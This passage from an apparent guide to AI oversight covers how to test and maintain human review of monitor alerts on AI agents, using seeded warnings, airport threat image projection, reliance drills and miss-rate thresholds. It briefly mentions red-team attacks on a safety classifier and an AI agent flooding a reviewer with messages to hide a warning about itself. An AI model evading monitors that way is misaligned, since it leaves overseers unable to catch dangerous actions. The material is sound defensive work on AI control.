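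If the monitor in the earlier examples paused a run at every alert, it would stop 90% of dangerous actions but cause about 100 needless pauses a day. A compromise is to pause only when nobody has responded by the deadline. In the example with 120 warnings, reviewers never acknowledged 15. Pausing those runs automatically would raise the number handled from 80 to 95, provided the pause still came in time to prevent harm. If reviewers also left an eighth of the false alerts unacknowledged, this approach would cause about 12 needless pauses a day.

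If a click can stop the countdown, the system offers no protection when a reviewer acknowledges an alert and then forgets it. Requiring a pause or a written reason for continuing covers those cases as well.

### Testing again after every change

A trial in Philadelphia shows how a successful fix can cause a new problem. Doctors often overrode an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Researchers gave some of them an alert that nearly blocked the prescription. Penn Medicine reports that 57.2% of these alerts led to the desired response, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But after six months the ethics board ended the trial, because four patients had been delayed in getting a drug they needed. None came to harm. A test that counted only responses to the alert would have missed these delays.

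Pausing an AI agent can do damage too, for instance if the agent is halfway through moving a database. A retest should therefore include some harmless runs where an interruption would do damage, and record how often the new design pauses them and for how long.

A change can also break something that used to work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, staged attacks against Anthropic's classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Apollo tested both versions on a separate set of attacks. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic could see that loss only because both versions were tested on the same attacks. A retest of reviewers should also include the kinds of warning they handled well before, as well as those they missed.

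Reviewers may remember the old scenarios, so the retest needs new ones of similar difficulty. If a company rewrites only the warning that did worst, the next result will probably be better even if the new wording is no clearer, because bad luck usually contributes to the worst result. The company can avoid mistaking luck for a clearer warning by giving half of the reviewers the old wording and the other half the new wording.

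## Checking in daily operation that warnings are still noticed

A pass applies to the people, software and workload on the days of the test, and all of these change. Companies replace their AI models and monitors. Agents take on more work and set off more alerts. Experienced reviewers leave the rota, and those who stay learn which alerts are usually false and may start closing them without checking them properly. The NRC's review programme for nuclear control rooms also continues after validation, with human performance monitoring as its twelfth and last element.

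### Changes that should trigger a new test

| Change since the last full test | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new AI model, or new permissions for agents | Kinds of dangerous action, time to harm | The time budget calculation, then the full test if the budget shrinks or new kinds of warning appear |
| A new monitor or threshold, or more agent activity | Number of alerts, share that are true | The full test if alerts per reviewer rise by a quarter or the true share falls by a quarter |
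| New alert wording, console or paging route | Delivery and understanding | An end-to-end delivery test and a short evaluation with a few reviewers |
| New staff in a third of the posts, or new duties | Skill and workload | The full test |
| A missed real warning | Possibly anything | An investigation, then a test with similar warnings |
| A year with none of these | Habits | The full test |

The quarter, the third and the year are examples. Whatever limits a company chooses, it should compare current conditions with those of the last full test, because small changes add up. If alerts per reviewer rise by 10% a month, no single month's increase looks alarming, but after four months each reviewer has 46% more alerts.

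### Threat image projection

Between full tests, a company can keep placing a few seeded warnings in real work. Airport security probably has the most experience with this method, although Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, point out that the idea is older and cite a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Many airports now use software called threat image projection (TIP), which works like this:

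1. The software takes a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other banned item and adds it to the image of a real passenger's bag, at a random position. It does this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a banned item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was fictional.
3. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added item, in case there is also a real one. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
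4. The software records a hit or a miss, and airports usually work out each screener's hit rate every six months.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that TIP measures something useful. The study analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at one European airport and compared the scores with covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real banned items through security. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than in TIP. A company should likewise trust seeded warnings more for detecting a decline in how often staff notice warnings than for measuring the exact miss rate for real ones.

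One reason for the gap may be that some planted items look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images. About a third had a visual flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The effect on scores seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, a later experiment with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that items poorly aligned with the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

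Familiarity could be a bigger problem. TIP scores rose over four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but the data can't show whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the roughly 1,000 images in each library. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A company that reused a dozen scenarios would have this problem much sooner. New scenarios should be about as hard as the ones they replace, because a harder set would look like a fall in attention.

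TIP may also improve detection, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports an experiment in which screeners got better at finding banned items in a set of bags that contained many, and the improvement lasted into a final set that contained few. A burst of seeded warnings might therefore make reviewers more attentive for a while. One seeded warning a day among 109 alerts hardly changes the share that are true, so it can measure attention but probably won't raise it much.

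There is less evidence about motivation. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that TIP motivates screeners by giving them regular feedback, but the research they cite is about workplace feedback in general. For *Airport security contradictions* (2018), Bassetti observed an Italian airport for two years and found that a change involving TIP had unplanned effects that could increase workers' resistance.

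Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the screen shows that the suspicious item was not a TIP image. In AI oversight, a reviewer whose last ten serious warnings were all drills might similarly relax when told that the next one is not a drill. The console should therefore never present "not a drill" as good news.

### Reliance drills

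TIP plants dangers that nothing has flagged. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately adds mistakes to an AI system's output and records whether the user rejects them. The aim is to find people who follow AI advice on problems they would solve better alone, so each mistake should be one that the user could catch without help.

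Their main example is a group of doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients' emails. The AI adds a small but important medical error to about one draft in a thousand, and a doctor who tries to send that draft fails the drill. The email system blocks the doctor's outgoing messages during the drill, so the error never reaches a patient. A doctor with an urgent message can suspend the drill.

A doctor who handles 40 such emails a day would meet a planted error about once every five weeks. A hospital with 100 such doctors would get about four results a day, so it would soon know how carefully its doctors check drafts in general but learn little about any one of them.

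The safeguard works because most emails can wait. Where a misleading output could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a training environment. For AI agents, a company should plant errors only in actions that its software can hold until the drill is over, since an error in a live run could spread before anyone stopped it.

Hunter and colleagues describe a trial that could show whether drills work, but they report no results. At least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI that gave wrong advice on one or two questions. Afterwards, the students would learn how they had done. No trial published since appears to have tested reliance drills. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used a similar method, but each session contained only one planted command, so it can't show whether repeated drills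 make people more careful at work.

### What logs show without seeding

A company's logs already cover every alert, so they can reveal changes between seeded warnings at almost no cost. Four measures are worth plotting each week:

- Time to acknowledge. A rise may mean that reviewers have too much to do. A sudden fall to a few seconds may mean that they are clicking just to stop the noise.
- Backlog, meaning the number of open alerts and the age of the oldest. It reveals overload early, but reviewers can clear it by closing alerts unread.
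- Time spent per decision. If an agent's log takes at least a minute to read, the share of decisions that took under ten seconds is more informative than the average.
- Approval rate, or for a monitor's alerts, the share that reviewers close without acting.

All four can mislead, because they don't show whether the decisions were right. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a four-month study of 22 airport screeners who worked in sessions of up to an hour. They inspected about 250,000 X-ray images, more than 6,000 of which contained planted items. The screeners decided slightly faster as a session went on, whether it was busy or quiet, but they missed more planted items over time only when they were inspecting many images per minute. Decision times alone would have suggested a problem in the quiet sessions too.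 (The screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the decline might be worse for people who can't.)

The approval rate is especially hard to interpret. The rise from 93% to 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts could mean that the agent was making fewer unreasonable requests, or that users were reading the prompts less carefully.

Here is an invented example in which agents make 1,000 requests a month and reviewers refuse 2% of the harmless ones:

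| | Dangerous requests | Share of these refused | Approval rate | Dangerous requests approved | Seeded requests refused, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 80% | 90% | 20 | 24 |
| Later, with a safer agent | 40 | 80% | 95% | 8 | 24 |
| Later, with less attentive reviewers | 100 | 33% | 95% | 67 | 10 |

The approval rate rises to 95% in both later cases, but eight times as many dangerous requests get through when reviewers are less attentive. The company can't tell the two cases apart from the log, because an approved dangerous request looks the same there as a harmless one. Approvals of seeded requests reveal the difference, because the company knows that reviewers should have refused those requests.

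The agent's dangerous requests may also have become harder to recognise. Seeded requests copied from old incidents would not reveal this, so someone should regularly investigate a random sample of approved requests and turn any dangerous ones into new seeded requests.

### Estimating workload from platform data

The proposal mentioned earlier to use the work platform as a sensor comes from Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. They designed it for a submarine, where one sailor would watch a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly 1,000 nodes while helping to track other vessels. The software would estimate the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 tracked vessels, for example, or three or more manoeuvres in an hour, would count as a high load. When the load was high, the software would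 hold back low-value alerts. It would show alerts more readily when the submarine was communicating with the outside, because an attack is more likely then.

Conklin and colleagues call the link between these data and the quality of human review a hypothesis. A company could test it with seeded warnings by comparing miss rates at high and low estimated workloads, much as Buser did with images per minute. The workload estimate must also be hard to manipulate. Otherwise, an AI agent that could flood a reviewer with messages might cause the software to hide a warning about itself. The designers leave out some signals partly because an attacker might influence them.

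They present it as an advantage that the method, unlike electrodes or eye trackers, requires no consent. In an office, this is also its main drawback. Counting someone's unread messages, open tickets and task switches creates a minute-by-minute record of their working day, which a manager could use to rank staff or question a break. The submarine version estimates the workload of a whole room. A company could similarly store only team totals, delete them after a few weeks, and tell reviewers what it collects and why.

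### A monthly check with 30 seeded warnings

Suppose the team that receives 109 alerts a day passed its full test with a miss rate of about 5%, and the company can tolerate 11%. It now adds one seeded warning a day at a random time, or 30 a month, so each of the ten reviewers gets about three. The company has to decide in advance how many misses in a month will trigger action:

| Misses that trigger action | Chance of a trigger if the miss rate is still 5% (a false trigger) | Chance if it has risen to 11% | Chance if it has risen to 20% |
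|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 6.1% | 42% | 88% |
| 5 or more | 1.6% | 23% | 74% |
| 6 or more | 0.3% | 10% | 57% |

A limit of five is reasonable. With a limit of four, the chance of at least one false trigger in a year would be 53%, and people might start to ignore the triggers too. With five, that chance is 17%, and if the miss rate rose to 20%, the company would have a 93% chance of finding out within two months.

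The monthly limit is poor at detecting a rise in the miss rate to 11%, so the company should add a second rule that covers three months together. If this rule triggers action at 10 or more misses in 90 warnings, it has a 1.5% chance of a false trigger and a 54% chance of detecting an 11% miss rate.

These figures assume that misses are independent. If they are correlated as in the earlier examples (ρ = 0.2, beta model), the chance of a false trigger at five misses rises from 1.6% to about 4%. By the earlier formula, a month with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 10%, so it doesn't prove safety.

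After a trigger, the company should put a second reviewer on each shift while it checks whether the misses share a type of warning, a time of day or a high workload. It should then repeat the relevant part of the full test. The company should also investigate single misses, but they don't justify a new test.

### Objections to drills

Drills take time from people who may already have too little. In this example, the seeded warnings add less than 1% to the number of alerts. At five minutes each, they take the team a total of two and a half hours a month. At 20 minutes each, they would take ten hours, which is still small compared with the time the team spends on about 3,000 false alerts.

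A reviewer busy with a seeded warning may respond late to a true one. If one person is on duty and nine true warnings arrive at random times each day, about one a month will arrive during the five minutes that person spends on a seeded warning, and it will wait a few minutes at most. False alerts cause the same delay and are 100 times as common. The console can shorten the delay by revealing that a warning was seeded as soon as the reviewer responds, as TIP does.

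Hunter and colleagues suggest timing drills to avoid medical emergencies, and a company should likewise suspend seeding during a serious incident. It should keep seeding when reviewers are merely busy, because misses are probably most common then.

Drills can also make employees suspicious. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious if someone could trick them at any moment, may start rejecting good AI advice, or may switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend a debriefing after each drill. A company can detect overcorrection by tracking how often reviewers pause runs for false alerts. If reviewers catch more seeded warnings but also make twice as many needless pauses, they may just have become more willing to pause. A little extra wariness is useful as long as the drills continue, since it should also help reviewers catch real dangers. If the company stops the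 drills, it can no longer rely on their results.

The most serious objection is that managers may use the results to punish staff. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores. An archived US Transportation Security Administration page, *Threat Image Projection*, presents TIP partly as a way to evaluate individual officers. Another, *Covert Testing*, describes covert tests as a way to find weaknesses in training, procedures and technology, rather than to catch an officer missing something.

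For AI warnings, looking for weaknesses in the system is better than judging individual reviewers, partly because a company would have too little data to judge them. Buser and colleagues found that an average of 214 planted items per screener were needed before scores were reliable enough for decisions that affect the person. At three planted warnings a month, a reviewer would need almost six years to receive that many. Even a reviewer who misses only 5% of warnings will miss at least one in about one month out of seven. A single miss is therefore weak evidence about the reviewer, but investigating it may still reveal a confusing alert or an unmanageable shift.
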